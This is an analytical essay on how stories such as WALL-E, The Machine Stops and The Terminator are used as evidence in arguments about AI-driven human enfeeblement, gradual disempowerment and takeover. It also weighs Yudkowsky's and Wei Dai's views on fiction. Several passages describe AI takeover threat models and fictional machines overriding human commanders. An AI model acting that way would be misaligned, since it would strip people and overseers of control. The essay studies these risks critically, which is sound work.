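# Fictional evidence and stories of comfortable disempowerment in AI risk arguments

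## Two ideas of human decline and the stories used to illustrate them

Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) involve no deaths or hunger. In these scenarios, machines do the work well, and people live pleasantly while losing their skills, their say in how society runs, or both. Writers often illustrate such warnings with stories, such as a 1909 tale about a Machine that looks after everyone, an old episode of *Star Trek*, or the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which robots attend to humans who drift around a spaceship in floating chairs.

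When someone arguing about AI says, "We will end up like the people in *WALL-E*," the remark could be shorthand for reasoning the speaker would willingly give in full, a prediction that offers the film in place of reasons, or an appeal to distaste for how those people live. The listener also has to guess which feature of those people the speaker means. The passengers are comfortable, physically weak and ignorant of much that their ancestors knew, and they do not run the ship. An argument that we will end up in one of these conditions may not support the others.

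### Losing ability

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, strength or judgement through reliance on machines. Russell (2019) discusses it in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of machines more capable than their makers. More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and together they have spent roughly a trillion person-years learning and teaching. This was necessary because paper can store knowledge but cannot act on it, so a civilisation could continue only if each new generation learned what it needed to know. AI can both store knowledge and use it, which removes the practical reason to teach it to children. Russell expects this change to be very hard to reverse.

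Russell grants that a machine that understood human preferences might well try to prevent this by insisting that people keep their skills and responsibilities, but he thinks people would overrule it. The problem is a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person add up to a result that harms everyone. Years of hard study look pointless to any one student when a machine already has the skill, but if every student reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell therefore looks for a cultural change in what people admire, which he likens to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He adds, a little awkwardly for the argument, that people might need help from superintelligent machines to bring it about.

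*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists enfeeblement among the ways AI could contribute to human extinction. Its "Type 2c" risk covers scenarios in which people become "physically or mentally weaker" through the assistance or interference of AI systems. The worry is that less capable people and institutions would mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherited from earlier generations. As a safeguard, Critch and Krueger propose that societies agree on metrics such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, and monitor them alongside physical health to detect any widespread decline. Researchers can test people for such a decline, which makes enfeeblement a fairly tractable claim to investigate.

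*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) argues that Russell's emphasis on knowledge and autonomy misses the capacity to care. Rousse treats this capacity as a set of skills: letting something strike you as important, putting a vague concern into words, committing yourself without guarantees, and coordinating with other people through requests and promises. A person could lose all of these skills and still score well on tests of numeracy and working memory. Including them makes enfeeblement a considerably broader idea and harder to measure.

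### Losing influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work.

Gradual decline differs from sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control quickly and against human wishes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, presents rapid seizure as the conventional account of AI catastrophe and gradual decline as a recent alternative. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power, and separately mentions that the spread of AI into more and more settings could make the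 world too complex for people to understand and shape. Unlike a takeover, a gradual decline needs no perpetrator or approximate date, and every step in it might be a purchase or hiring decision that somebody was free to refuse.

Ability and influence can come apart, and it helps to have a case in each direction.

Most of the material on people who are capable but have no leverage comes from Critch and Krueger, under a different heading, "Type 2b", the economic displacement of humans. They imagine companies that run without human staff, at first in fields such as finance or supply-chain management and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. Nothing in the scenario makes people less capable, but a whole nation of healthy, well-trained engineers,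 nurses and farmers could go on strike without stopping any factories.

The reverse case is an old queen who can no longer read a treaty or follow a budget, but whose ministers still carry out her orders because law and custom require everyone to obey her. Critch and Krueger offer an everyday version as an analogy for a person delegating work to an AI system. Alice, a chief executive, delegates to an employee named Bob. She can fire him, and once she does, the other employees will typically stop accommodating his plans. This would be true even if Bob were better than Alice at every part of the job, because her control depends on the law and on other people's compliance.

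The queen's position is less secure than it looks, though. Alice needs to understand Bob to some degree to delegate effectively, and a queen who cannot follow the treaty may end up signing whatever her ministers hand her. Weakness can reduce influence in this way. People who lose influence can also become weaker, because they have less reason to keep up their skills when their work and opinions no longer count. The two kinds of loss will therefore often occur together, which helps explain why people confuse them.

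Schooling rebuilds ability, but it does not by itself give people bargaining power. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that his big personal fear was of humanity being disempowered. He named *WALL-E* and *Idiocracy*, a 2006 comedy about a future population that has grown stupid, as depictions of this, and he offered education as the way to avoid it. As he worded it, his fear was about losing influence, but *Idiocracy* and education both concern ability. When Patel pressed him on whether education would keep people in control of AI, Karpathy conceded that in the long term it was "a bit of a losing game".

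Journalists also mix the two ideas. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, applies the phrase "gradual disempowerment" to people who cede more of their thinking and decision making to AI. People who stop thinking problems through lose practice, which affects their ability. Letting AI make the decisions is closer to a loss of influence, but one person's influence over what to cook or which job to take is very different from humanity's influence over the state.

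Bales draws a similar distinction between incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation is broader than enfeeblement, because people who lose access to food and shelter are incapacitated even if they keep all their strength and skills. Disenfranchisement is much closer to what writers on gradual disempowerment describe. Bales discusses it as a possible result of takeover, but the same loss of influence could also happen gradually.

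### Comfort without control

Comfortable disempowerment is a condition in which people live well but no longer steer their society. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, an introduction for general readers, opens with a fictional example set in 2040. Money is abundant, entertainment suits every whim and AI companions make superb conversation. A visitor to this world then discovers that nobody needs them for a job and that they have no real power to do anything.

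The definition of comfortable disempowerment does not mention ability. A society of athletes and scholars could meet it if its members had no way to change the society's course. The humans in *WALL-E* are comfortable, weak and lacking in control, so a writer who cites the film without explanation could mean any or all of the three.

It also matters whether the power at stake is individual or collective. The essay *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) observes that the median person today has a negligible effect on humanity's trajectory and is still reasonably happy, with work, family and hobbies to enjoy. That is a fair point against the 2040 sketch, which dwells on one person's powerlessness. But although a single voter hardly ever decides an election, voters together do remove governments, and they would lose that collective power.

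The essay's further point is harder to dismiss. Even now, a tiny fraction of humanity influences most large developments. For nearly everyone else, the change might therefore be from a world that a few other people steer to one that no people steer, and it is unclear whether they would notice. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement does distinguish the two cases. It rules out human control in any form, whether by democratic consultation or by the whims of a single dictator, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if a population lost its say to a human dictator.

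### The stories

Six stories illustrate the range.

- *The Machine Stops* (1909), by the English novelist E. M. Forster, imagines people who live inside a Machine that meets all their needs and who understand less and less about how it works.
- *With Folded Hands* (1947), by the American science fiction writer Jack Williamson, begins when robots arrive in a town with instructions to serve people and guard them from harm, and start to take every task out of human hands.
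- "The Return of the Archons" (1967), an episode of *Star Trek*, takes the crew of a starship to a planet where a computer called Landru keeps the population placid and obedient.
- "The Apple" (1967), from the same series, shows villagers in a garden-like world who serve a machine called Vaal, which looks after them in return.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is a film in which the United States puts its nuclear missiles under the command of a supercomputer, which begins to issue orders of its own.
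- *WALL-E* (2008) takes place centuries after humanity left a garbage-strewn Earth, and its human characters live on the starship *Axiom*, where robots do everything for them.

The stories illustrate different kinds of loss. The scientists in *Colossus* keep their skills but lose command of the missiles, in something close to a sudden takeover. Forster's characters lose ability as ritual replaces engineering knowledge. Williamson's townspeople can still do many things, but the robots will not let them. None of the six stories fits gradual disempowerment very well in the strict sense, where institutions slowly stop needing people.

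### Four uses of a story in an argument

People may use a story in an argument about AI for any of four purposes, and each needs a different kind of scrutiny.

A story serves as an illustration when the speaker already has an argument and wants the listener to picture its conclusion. Russell uses *WALL-E* this way. He first describes the trillion person-years of learning and the vanishing incentive to continue it, then compares the outcome to an endless cruise on a ship run by machines, as in the film. Removing the film would not weaken his reasoning, which is a good test of whether a story serves only as an illustration. Such a story can still do harm. Critch and Krueger list association with science fiction among the things that could impair discussion of AI risk, since people may take a danger less seriously when it reminds them of entertainment.

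A fictional insight is an idea that a reader first meets in a story and then judges on other grounds. Forster's ritualised engineers, for example, raise the testable question of whether people who supervise automated systems lose the understanding they would need to repair them. The story is useful for raising the question, but it is not evidence for any answer, which has to come from studies of actual operators.

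Some speakers use a story as evidence of what will happen, treating its invented events as if they showed what happens in the real world. This is called fictional evidence. An example is "Look what became of the passengers on the *Axiom*," when the screenwriters chose what became of them. Few people would defend the argument when it is stated this plainly, but a story's correct predictions can make a similar argument look respectable. Russell calls *The Machine Stops* remarkable for its prescience and credits the 1909 story with depicting the internet, videoconferencing, tablet computers and online courses. He does not conclude that Forster was therefore right about human decline, but a reader might easily do so. That conclusion would need much more support, including a count of what the story got wrong and some idea of how many other stories of the period made equally confident guesses that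 are now forgotten.

A story can also test what we value, however unlikely its events are. Asking yourself whether you would accept the life of an *Axiom* passenger, safe and entertained, may show you what you want besides comfort, even if no such ship could ever exist. A philosopher's thought experiment can work the same way. But the story's details can confuse the test, because viewers may be reacting to the passengers' flabby bodies rather than to their lack of control over the ship. A more careful test would change one thing at a time, first imagining passengers who are fit and learned but have no control over the ship's course, and then passengers who are frail but still give the orders.

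One sentence can have several of these uses at once, and the remark about *WALL-E* probably does. A listener may then take support for one use as support for another. Someone who dislikes life on the *Axiom*, for example, has learned something about their own values, but can easily come away feeling that they have learned something about how likely such a future is.

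## The case against treating stories as evidence

Someone treats a story as evidence when they go from disliking life on the *Axiom* to expecting that people will live that way. The best-known argument against this is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reports that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject, people replied that he must mean something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Terminator* a military computer starts a nuclear war and sends machines to kill the survivors. In *The Matrix* machines keep people in capsules and make them experience a simulated world.

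A person can reject films like *The Matrix* as evidence and still think AI very dangerous, as Yudkowsky does. He complains that the film makes people picture robot armies winning a long war, when a machine far more intelligent than people might not need to fight one.

The people Yudkowsky argues with say they want the film only as a starting point and do not claim that it is true. A science fiction author has already tried to picture the future, so it seems wasteful to start from nothing. Yudkowsky gives several replies to this reasonable-sounding defence, some stronger than others.

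### Storytelling and forecasting

Even the most careful science fiction writer has to put the story first, and a story has different requirements from a forecast. Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* similarly describes science fiction as starting with the question "What if...?" but giving answers that are literature and not science.

For details, Yudkowsky refers readers to the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2006 passed on a list by John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction author. Cramer thought science fiction writers had an unimpressive record as prophets, and in 1990 he described how good storytelling gets in the way of accurate prediction. A technology that is too powerful removes the suspense, so authors limit it. A future that is too strange confuses readers, so most authors extend the present in a straight line and change only a few things. A novel follows a small group of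 people, while a real technological revolution has thousands of important participants. Authors also cannot write characters much cleverer than themselves, which is a problem for stories about a machine cleverer than everyone.

The biggest problem with using stories as evidence about gradual disempowerment is probably that they follow only a few characters. If people lose influence through millions of separate decisions to buy software or leave a job unfilled, no single scene can show that loss.

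These habits of storytelling may also affect what audiences find believable. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called this effect good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). He was cataloguing the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential, and wanted to know how far people could trust their sense of which were realistic. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction. If films, television and novels shape our intuitions about which futures are plausible, we will overrate scenarios that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to take its place. That scenario would be no fun to watch, but it may be much more probable than one in which heroes beat off an invasion of robot warriors.

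His remedy is to be more confident in boring hypotheses and less confident in dramatic ones. This would shift probability towards the dangers that are hardest to turn into good stories, and might raise the total probability of all the dangers combined. He makes this argument conditionally, though, and doesn't measure the bias. He calls the psychology of risk perception a rather messy field, and warns that even firm findings about how people judge personal risks might not apply to how they judge risks to the species. Good-story bias is a plausible hypothesis that still needs to be tested on audiences.

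Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for such distortions would not be enough, because a story follows one outcome while a forecast spreads probability over many. In his parody of a story written as a forecast, a hero boards an alien spacecraft armed with a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%), with the last 5% going to outcomes too minor to list. A whole novel like this would be unreadable, so the author has to decide what the hero is holding, even if the characters don't know.

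One commenter, who had once tried to plot a story with the rules of a role-playing game, doubted that probability was the real problem. Yudkowsky replied that a rational analysis of the stock market has to be able to give, say, a 60% chance of a rise and 40% of a fall. Rolling a ten-sided die, getting a seven and announcing that the market will fall discards that information. An author who knows a lot about the possible futures still has to discard most of that knowledge to write a story about one of them.

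### Many details under one label

The author chooses a single line of events and fills it with details, and the audience then gives the whole story a short name such as "the *Matrix* scenario" or "*WALL-E*". The name makes the story feel like one claim, but it contains many, and each added claim makes the whole less probable.

In *WALL-E*, machines do nearly all the work, and the passengers have become physically weak, have stopped talking face to face, live where a central computer decides, and are content. If someone thinks each of these five things has a 70% chance of coming true, and that one coming true doesn't affect the chances of the others, they should put the chance of all five at 0.7⁵, or about 17%. So even though they find each part of the picture likely, they should expect the whole picture to be wrong about five times in six.

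The details of a decent story are not really independent. If machines do all the work, for instance, physical weakness becomes more likely. When details tend to occur together, the chance that all five come true lies between 17% and 70%, and it reaches 70% only if they always do. The calculation also doesn't count against a speaker who mentions *WALL-E* only to warn that people will lose control of their society. That warning needs only one of the five details, so pointing out that nobody will live in a floating chair doesn't rebut it.

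### Starting a discussion from a film

A defender of films could also reply that someone only asked about the bundle, without asserting it. Yudkowsky thinks that even asking does damage, and he uses some numbers from information theory to explain why.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities in half. A hundred such answers would single out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. After 98 answers, four candidates are left, and two more answers identify the right one. Real evidence rarely divides the possibilities so neatly, but the arithmetic is much the same if each bit doubles the odds. A possibility that starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ reaches about 1 to 4 after 98 bits, and 32 to 1 in favour after seven more.

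Nearly all of the work, then, goes into finding a possibility that deserves attention rather than confirming it. A person who opens by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a proposition of about 100 bits without the 98 bits of evidence needed to justify singling it out (both figures are illustrative). That person has skipped weighing what they know and don't know, widening their estimates to allow for surprises, and deciding which questions matter. As Wei Dai later replied, a story may still supply a fictional insight, but "yes or no?" is a poor way to begin judging one.

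The choice of film also steers the conversation that follows, even when nobody presents the film as a prediction. Negotiators know that whoever controls the terms of a debate nearly controls its outcome. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001: A Space Odyssey* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. People who have *The Matrix* in mind see a struggle between two sides and ask who will win. They are much less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind an engineer could build, or how much depends on the starting conditions.

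*WALL-E* also skews the discussion, but in a different direction. It leads people to ask about personal habits, such as whether humans are lazy and whether screens are bad for us. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment wants to ask why a government would keep listening to citizens once it no longer needs their work and taxes, and the film doesn't lead people to that question.

Yudkowsky observes that people who know a film is made up still remember it and reason from it as they would from history. Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date on which the machines attack. Yet when he asked people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they would answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, they sounded as if they were citing a precedent, as if the war had taken place on another planet or brought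 down an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century.

He gives a second example from *Star Trek*, whose Borg are cold, heavy-footed beings, part human and part machine. After seeing three of them, a viewer has a category for such beings. When someone proposes connecting brains to computers, the viewer wonders whether the future will contain Borg instead of asking how anyone knows that such a connection makes people less kind. Similarly, a viewer who has watched the *Axiom*'s passengers in their floating chairs may feel they know a kind of person, "people whom machines look after", although those passengers are fictional.

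These observations are perceptive, but they rest on conversations that Yudkowsky remembers. He also argues that a two-hour film must badly distort our judgement, since glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates of probability, but he cites no experiment with films. Studies of audiences would be needed to show how much films change people's minds. Treating the *Axiom* as a precedent would be a logical mistake however few people did it.

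### How much a film can count for

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the forecast is false. The larger the ratio, the more the evidence supports the forecast.

Suppose that, before considering any films, you give a 5% chance to the forecast that people will end up comfortable and powerless. Suppose also that film studios like this sort of story, so the chance of their making one is 0.9 whether or not the forecast is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the forecast is true in 50, and 45 of those have the film. It is false in the other 950, and 855 of those have the film. The forecast is therefore true in 45 of the 900 worlds with the film, which is the same 5% you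 started with.

The film is evidence for the forecast only if it is more likely to be made in worlds where the forecast is true. If studios made it with probability 0.9 in those worlds and 0.6 in the rest, a 5% credence in the forecast would rise to about 7%. Such a gap is hard to explain, since screenwriters can't see the future. The most plausible explanation is that they notice current trends, such as rising screen time, and that those trends really do lead to the forecast outcome. But anyone can look at the trends directly, and a person who has already taken the screen time figures into account gets no further evidence from a film that the same figures inspired.

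An author's choices can still carry some weight as evidence, an exception Yudkowsky found when he caught himself in the fallacy. Someone in a discussion said that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not seem to think connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much, and offered as proof Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized he was treating a fictional character as real. He concluded that it would be fair to cite Vinge's decision to write the character that way, as long as one remembered that Vinge might have made it for the sake of the plot and not because he expected implants to disappoint.

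A story is usually weak evidence because its characters only loosely reflect the author's opinion, and that opinion is only loosely tied to the truth. Take the claim that brain implants would help only modestly, and suppose, with invented numbers, that an author's private opinion on it is right 60% of the time. Authors who accept the claim make a character with an implant unimpressive 60% of the time. Authors who expect great things of implants still do so 50% of the time, since readers need somebody they can follow. The chance of an unimpressive character is then 56% if the claim is true and 54% if it is false, so reading about one should raise a 5% estimate that the claim is true to about 5.2%.

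Some authors deserve more credit than this. Hanson's *The Economics of Science Fiction* describes hard science fiction as a genre whose authors try hard to stay realistic, surrounded by a community that tries to make projections true to our best understanding of the world. Hanson also observes that academics hardly discuss the more distant future. Where that is true, a conscientious novelist may be one of the few people to have thought a subject through. It is less true of AI now that researchers publish forecasts with probabilities attached. As with Forster, we also have to count the wrong predictions alongside the correct ones. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay credits Jules Verne with a fairly accurate travel time to the Moon, Arthur C. Clarke with communications satellites and John Brunner with computer worms, but also points to all the fictional space pirates who have robot servants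 and still navigate by slide rule.

Even with the most scrupulous novelist, only the author's opinion counts as evidence, not the events of the plot, and asking for that opinion would be simpler than inferring it from a story.

### A test case

Most people who mention *WALL-E* give it only a sentence, so it is hard to tell how much their argument depends on the film. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World* (Ghaffar, 2022) is a whole paper about it, with references that let readers check what supports each claim. Faisal Ghaffar wrote it in the systems design engineering department at the University of Waterloo.

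Much of the paper uses the film harmlessly, because the facts about real robots come from outside the film. Ghaffar takes abilities of the film's robots, such as avoiding obstacles, following a path, recognising objects and flying, and compares each with machines and software that engineers have built. He finds published work on path planning for warehouse robots, for example, and judges that nobody could yet reproduce the way the film's robots learn.

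The abstract, however, opens with the current trend in technology and then states that robots will "definitely take over all of the major and minor jobs", that people will forget their reality, that robots will start making decisions about human life and the planet, and that people will take back control with the help of some of the robots. This is the plot of *WALL-E* in the future tense. Ghaffar introduces the film only afterwards, as one that tells "such a story".

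His critical discussion contains the warnings, and it cites just two outside studies.

| Claim in the discussion | What happens in the film | Outside study |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on technology harms mental and physical growth | Passengers watch screens, do not talk to each other and cannot get back into their chairs after a fall | One, from child health care |
| Over-reliance could bring human life to an end | Ghaffar reads this as the film's message | None |
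| Full autonomy for robots endangers people | The autopilot overrides the captain | None on the danger; one on how to measure people's trust in robots |
| Humans take better care of each other than robots do | No particular scene | None |
| Advanced technologies cannot tell friend from foe | A probe robot fires at everything that moves | None |
| Emotions could distract a robot from its task | WALL-E abandons his rubbish collection | None |

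The claim about the end of human life does not fit the plot. In Ghaffar's own summary, people live on the ship for almost 700 years and then return to Earth to start again.

The first claim is the closest to enfeeblement, and its citation is a 2013 article by Mesman and colleagues on the impact of "technology dependence" on children and their families. In child health research, the phrase usually refers to children who need medical devices to stay alive. *A systematic concept analysis of 'technology dependent'* (Brenner, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 164 articles and found this use of the term, with devices including ventilators, pacemakers, feeding tubes and dialysis machines. In an engineering paper about floating chairs, however, the phrase suggests children who use tablets too much.

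Mesman's article appeared in a journal of paediatric health care, and several of its authors have published on children with complex medical needs, so it very probably concerns these children. If so, it does not support the claim. The family of a child on a ventilator turned to the machine because the child was already ill, so relying on it did not cause the child's weakness.

Without the film, Ghaffar's case for human decline consists of one citation that is probably about something else. His paper is short and rather easy to criticize, and it cannot show how common the mistake is among people who write about AI risk. But it does show how natural the move from evidence to fiction can look. The paper describes the passengers right after a sentence about real harm and its citation, so a reader in a hurry could easily take them for part of the findings.

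### The same error in reverse

Many people, by contrast, hear that AI might leave humanity without influence, recognise the idea from a film, and conclude that it is fantasy. Critch and Krueger feared this reaction.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had seen this happen while writing a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The commenter gave talks on whether the reason might be self-replicating killing machines, known as berserkers after Fred Saberhagen's novels. The commenter noticed that some listeners did not take the question very seriously, though they might well be concerned about other, more "normal" threats to humanity. This is one speaker's impression of an audience, and the listeners may simply have thought berserkers improbable. The commenter advised mentioning fiction only when it bears directly on the point, when there is a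 good reason to credit it, and when it will not bias people too much to think about the argument. The commenter's paper mentioned Saberhagen only to credit him with the concept.

If studios would make a film with probability 0.9 whether or not the forecast it depicts is true, the film is not evidence for or against the forecast, and a 5% estimate should stay at 5%. The film would count against the forecast only if studios were more likely to make it when the forecast was false. Fiction sometimes depicts things that later happen, as Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" did with videoconferencing.

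Bostrom recommends lowering one's confidence in dramatic scenarios to correct for good-story bias, because fiction may have inflated our intuitions about them. A more careful sceptic might apply this correction to the prediction that people will lose influence. But the correction doesn't apply to someone who bases that prediction on an argument about wages and taxes rather than on fiction, so the sceptic needs to find a flaw in the argument itself.

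### Whether stories of comfort escape the objection

Yudkowsky's chief targets are *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which machines and people are enemies, but the argument from probability applies equally to gentler stories such as *WALL-E* and *The Machine Stops*. Forster invented his Machine as freely as anyone invented the Terminator, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 in both cases. An added detail also lowers the probability of a gentle story as much as that of a violent one.

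There are serious arguments for taking both risks seriously, including those of Russell, Critch and Krueger on comfortable disempowerment and many by Yudkowsky on sudden takeover. A speaker who brings up a film about either risk still needs an argument of this kind.

Bostrom shows how to mention a story of comfort without using it as evidence. One of the dangers he considers is a world in which people survive but never develop much further. He says this might happen if a religious or ecological movement came to dominate the world and surveillance or mind control made its government safe from revolt. He names *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel of a contented and managed society, only after giving this explanation, as a well-known scenario of this type. The novel's fame did not raise his estimate of the risk, and he thought this whole class of outcome much less probable than sudden extinction.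 He is also troubled by Huxley's world because progress stops, which is a different objection from the one that writers on disempowerment would make.

One way stories of comfort differ from stories like *The Terminator* is that they look more like ordinary life. Nobody has met a robot army, so *The Terminator* seems far-fetched, which gives viewers some protection against treating it as evidence. But most people have seen a family in a restaurant looking at their phones. When the *Axiom*'s passengers do much the same in *WALL-E*, the scene feels like confirmation. Having seen some people behave this way on some evenings makes it easier to believe that a whole species could become unable to run its own affairs, which nobody has seen. Ghaffar makes this jump in a paragraph on the passengers. The objection may matter more for *WALL-E* than for *The Matrix*, because the mistake is harder to notice.

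The other difference concerns good-story bias. A slow, comfortable decline with no culprit is almost as hard to film as Bostrom's sudden extinction, so if he is right about audiences, people will tend to underestimate how likely it is. *WALL-E* makes the subject filmable by adding an autopilot that defies the captain, a fight, and a voyage home. The bias would lead viewers to overestimate the likelihood of those additions. Someone correcting for it should become less confident that there will be a machine to switch off and a moment to do it, and should give somewhat more weight to a decline that has neither.

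## The case for citing stories

The best defence of learning from stories is a 2010 reply to Yudkowsky by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money. Dai accepted most of Yudkowsky's objection. He agreed that fiction gives readers little evidence, but argued that it can give them insight, which he treats as separate. As an example, he listed ideas he had taken from one work of fiction published in 1992, which he said had greatly influenced his life.

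### Possibilities people had not considered

Dai first imagines a perfect reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows and gives every hypothesis a sensible starting probability. A novel could not give this reasoner new ideas, because the reasoner would already have thought of them all. Real people have limited time and attention, so they consider only a few possibilities. One of the main ways they gain insight is by coming across a hypothesis that they should take seriously but had never considered, rather than one they had wrongly thought the evidence ruled out.

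Suppose a woman considers only two futures with advanced AI, one in which people flourish and one in which machines kill everyone, and divides 100% between them. Nothing she observes can make her expect a third future, because she has given it no probability. Then she reads *The Machine Stops*. After thinking about why people bother to learn things, she gives 5% to a future in which people are comfortable but powerless, leaving 95% for the other two. If she later sees something ten times as likely in that future as in the others, the odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, and her estimate rises to about 34%.

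Her 5% came from thinking about people's reasons to learn, and Forster's plot did not add to it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a film left a 5% estimate unchanged because the person had already thought of the forecast.

One commenter under Dai's essay got an early notion of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently from watching the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*. The commenter thought this might later have helped in understanding a goal-seeking process with nothing human about it. But the commenter didn't find the plot realistic, and pointed out that a real T-1000 would have finished its mission as soon as it had a clear line of sight to its target.

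Another commenter said that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had seemed to offer an amazingly useful new perspective, but in retrospect it had made them too paranoid. Dai asked whether people could learn to separate the insights in fiction from the distractions, and he left the question open.

One sensible way to cite a story is to present its outcome alongside others. *Gnirut* (2018), an essay on what people would do in a world of autonomous machines, raises the possibility that they will end up "fat and lazy, although potentially happy" like the humans in *WALL-E*, but also that they might be rich and bored or sink into pessimism. Readers can consider the *WALL-E* outcome without being asked to accept it.

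### Would serious analysis do the job better?

A commenter objected that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis, since asking directly what could happen should produce more useful results than asking which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining story. The other person in the exchange agreed that this would be ideal, but argued that most people would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had had to wait for serious studies.

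The value of this reply depends on the date and the reader. When Forster published his story in 1909, nobody was researching human dependence on intelligent machines. Researchers can now read Russell, Critch and Krueger, and Kulveit and colleagues, so they hardly need to get the hypothesis from *WALL-E*, but many other people have seen the film and will never read any of that work.

The objector illustrated the difference with the Terminator and the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Both are invented, so the real difference is their purpose. Somebody designed the paperclip maximizer to answer a question about goals, whereas the makers of *The Terminator* wanted to thrill an audience. Philosophers and scientists call a case invented to answer a question a thought experiment, and the strongest philosophical defence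 of fiction compares stories to thought experiments.

### What a thought experiment controls

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes the central puzzle as how anyone could learn about reality just by thinking, and where the new knowledge would come from without new data.

What we learn from a thought experiment sometimes comes from beliefs we already have. To test the old view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On that view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. This shows, without a physical experiment, that the old view contradicts itself.

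Catherine Elgin, a philosopher of art and science, thinks that fictions in both fields can advance understanding in this sort of way. She regards thought experiments as scientific fictions and explains their usefulness through what she calls exemplification. An object exemplifies a feature when it has the feature and refers to it. All paint is viscous, for example, but most paintings don't draw attention to this, while Jackson Pollock's *Number One* does so with its clots and dribbles. Similarly, physicists made the constancy of the speed of light stand out by timing light over equal distances in different directions.

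This account explains well how a film can help someone notice a feature of ordinary life they had missed. A person who has watched the *Axiom*'s passengers may be quicker to notice when a convenience is replacing a skill. But an exemplar doesn't show how common a feature is or what it leads to.

Films also lack some of the controls that make thought experiments useful. Galileo states his few assumptions. Anyone can repeat the experiment with bricks or cannonballs, and it works just as well when told dully. *WALL-E* mixes its assumptions with music, jokes and a lonely robot, and it is hard to say which of these an audience is responding to. Readers of a thought experiment can also work out for themselves what follows from the set-up, whereas in a film the screenwriters have already decided.

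A short list of assumptions can mislead people too. *In defence of fictional examples*, by Alex Fisher, discusses Ticking Bomb, a case in which torturing a suspect is the only way to learn about a coming attack and save many lives. Many people conclude from it that torture is permissible at least in principle. But the case assumes that torture produces true information, when real victims often say something false to end their suffering. The philosopher Katherine Furman uses this example to argue that philosophers should work with real cases more often. Fisher replies that her criticism doesn't count against novels and films, which are often less simplified than thought experiments.

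*The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) goes further and argues that science fiction and fantasy let readers appraise the consequences of philosophical ideas better than thought experiments do. Both rely on people's ability to imagine events in advance, but fiction is better at drawing readers in and moving them, partly through seemingly irrelevant details. This argument has some merit. The sentence "people have everything they need and no power" doesn't describe how these people would spend their time, while Forster's story shows them listening to one another's lectures. But such details can make a future feel likely as well as vivid.

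Fisher thinks a story can sometimes show that something happens in the real world. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to introduce testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes people give too little weight to what someone says. The trial in the novel is invented, but readers recognise the racial attitudes in it and know that those attitudes led to similar injustices in many real places. Fisher thinks a story can do this only if real social and historical facts constrain it in the respects that matter.

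*WALL-E* only partly meets this condition. Many people are already absorbed in their screens as the film's passengers are, but no society has gone centuries without work. Fisher's argument therefore supports citing the film to describe an existing habit, but gives little support for citing it to predict where that habit leads.

Fisher also points out that a novelist can tell readers exactly what a character is thinking, while scholars may argue for years about the thoughts of a real person. This helps in working out what a concept covers, but it is less helpful for finding out whether people would mind losing control of their society, since the novelist makes up the answer.

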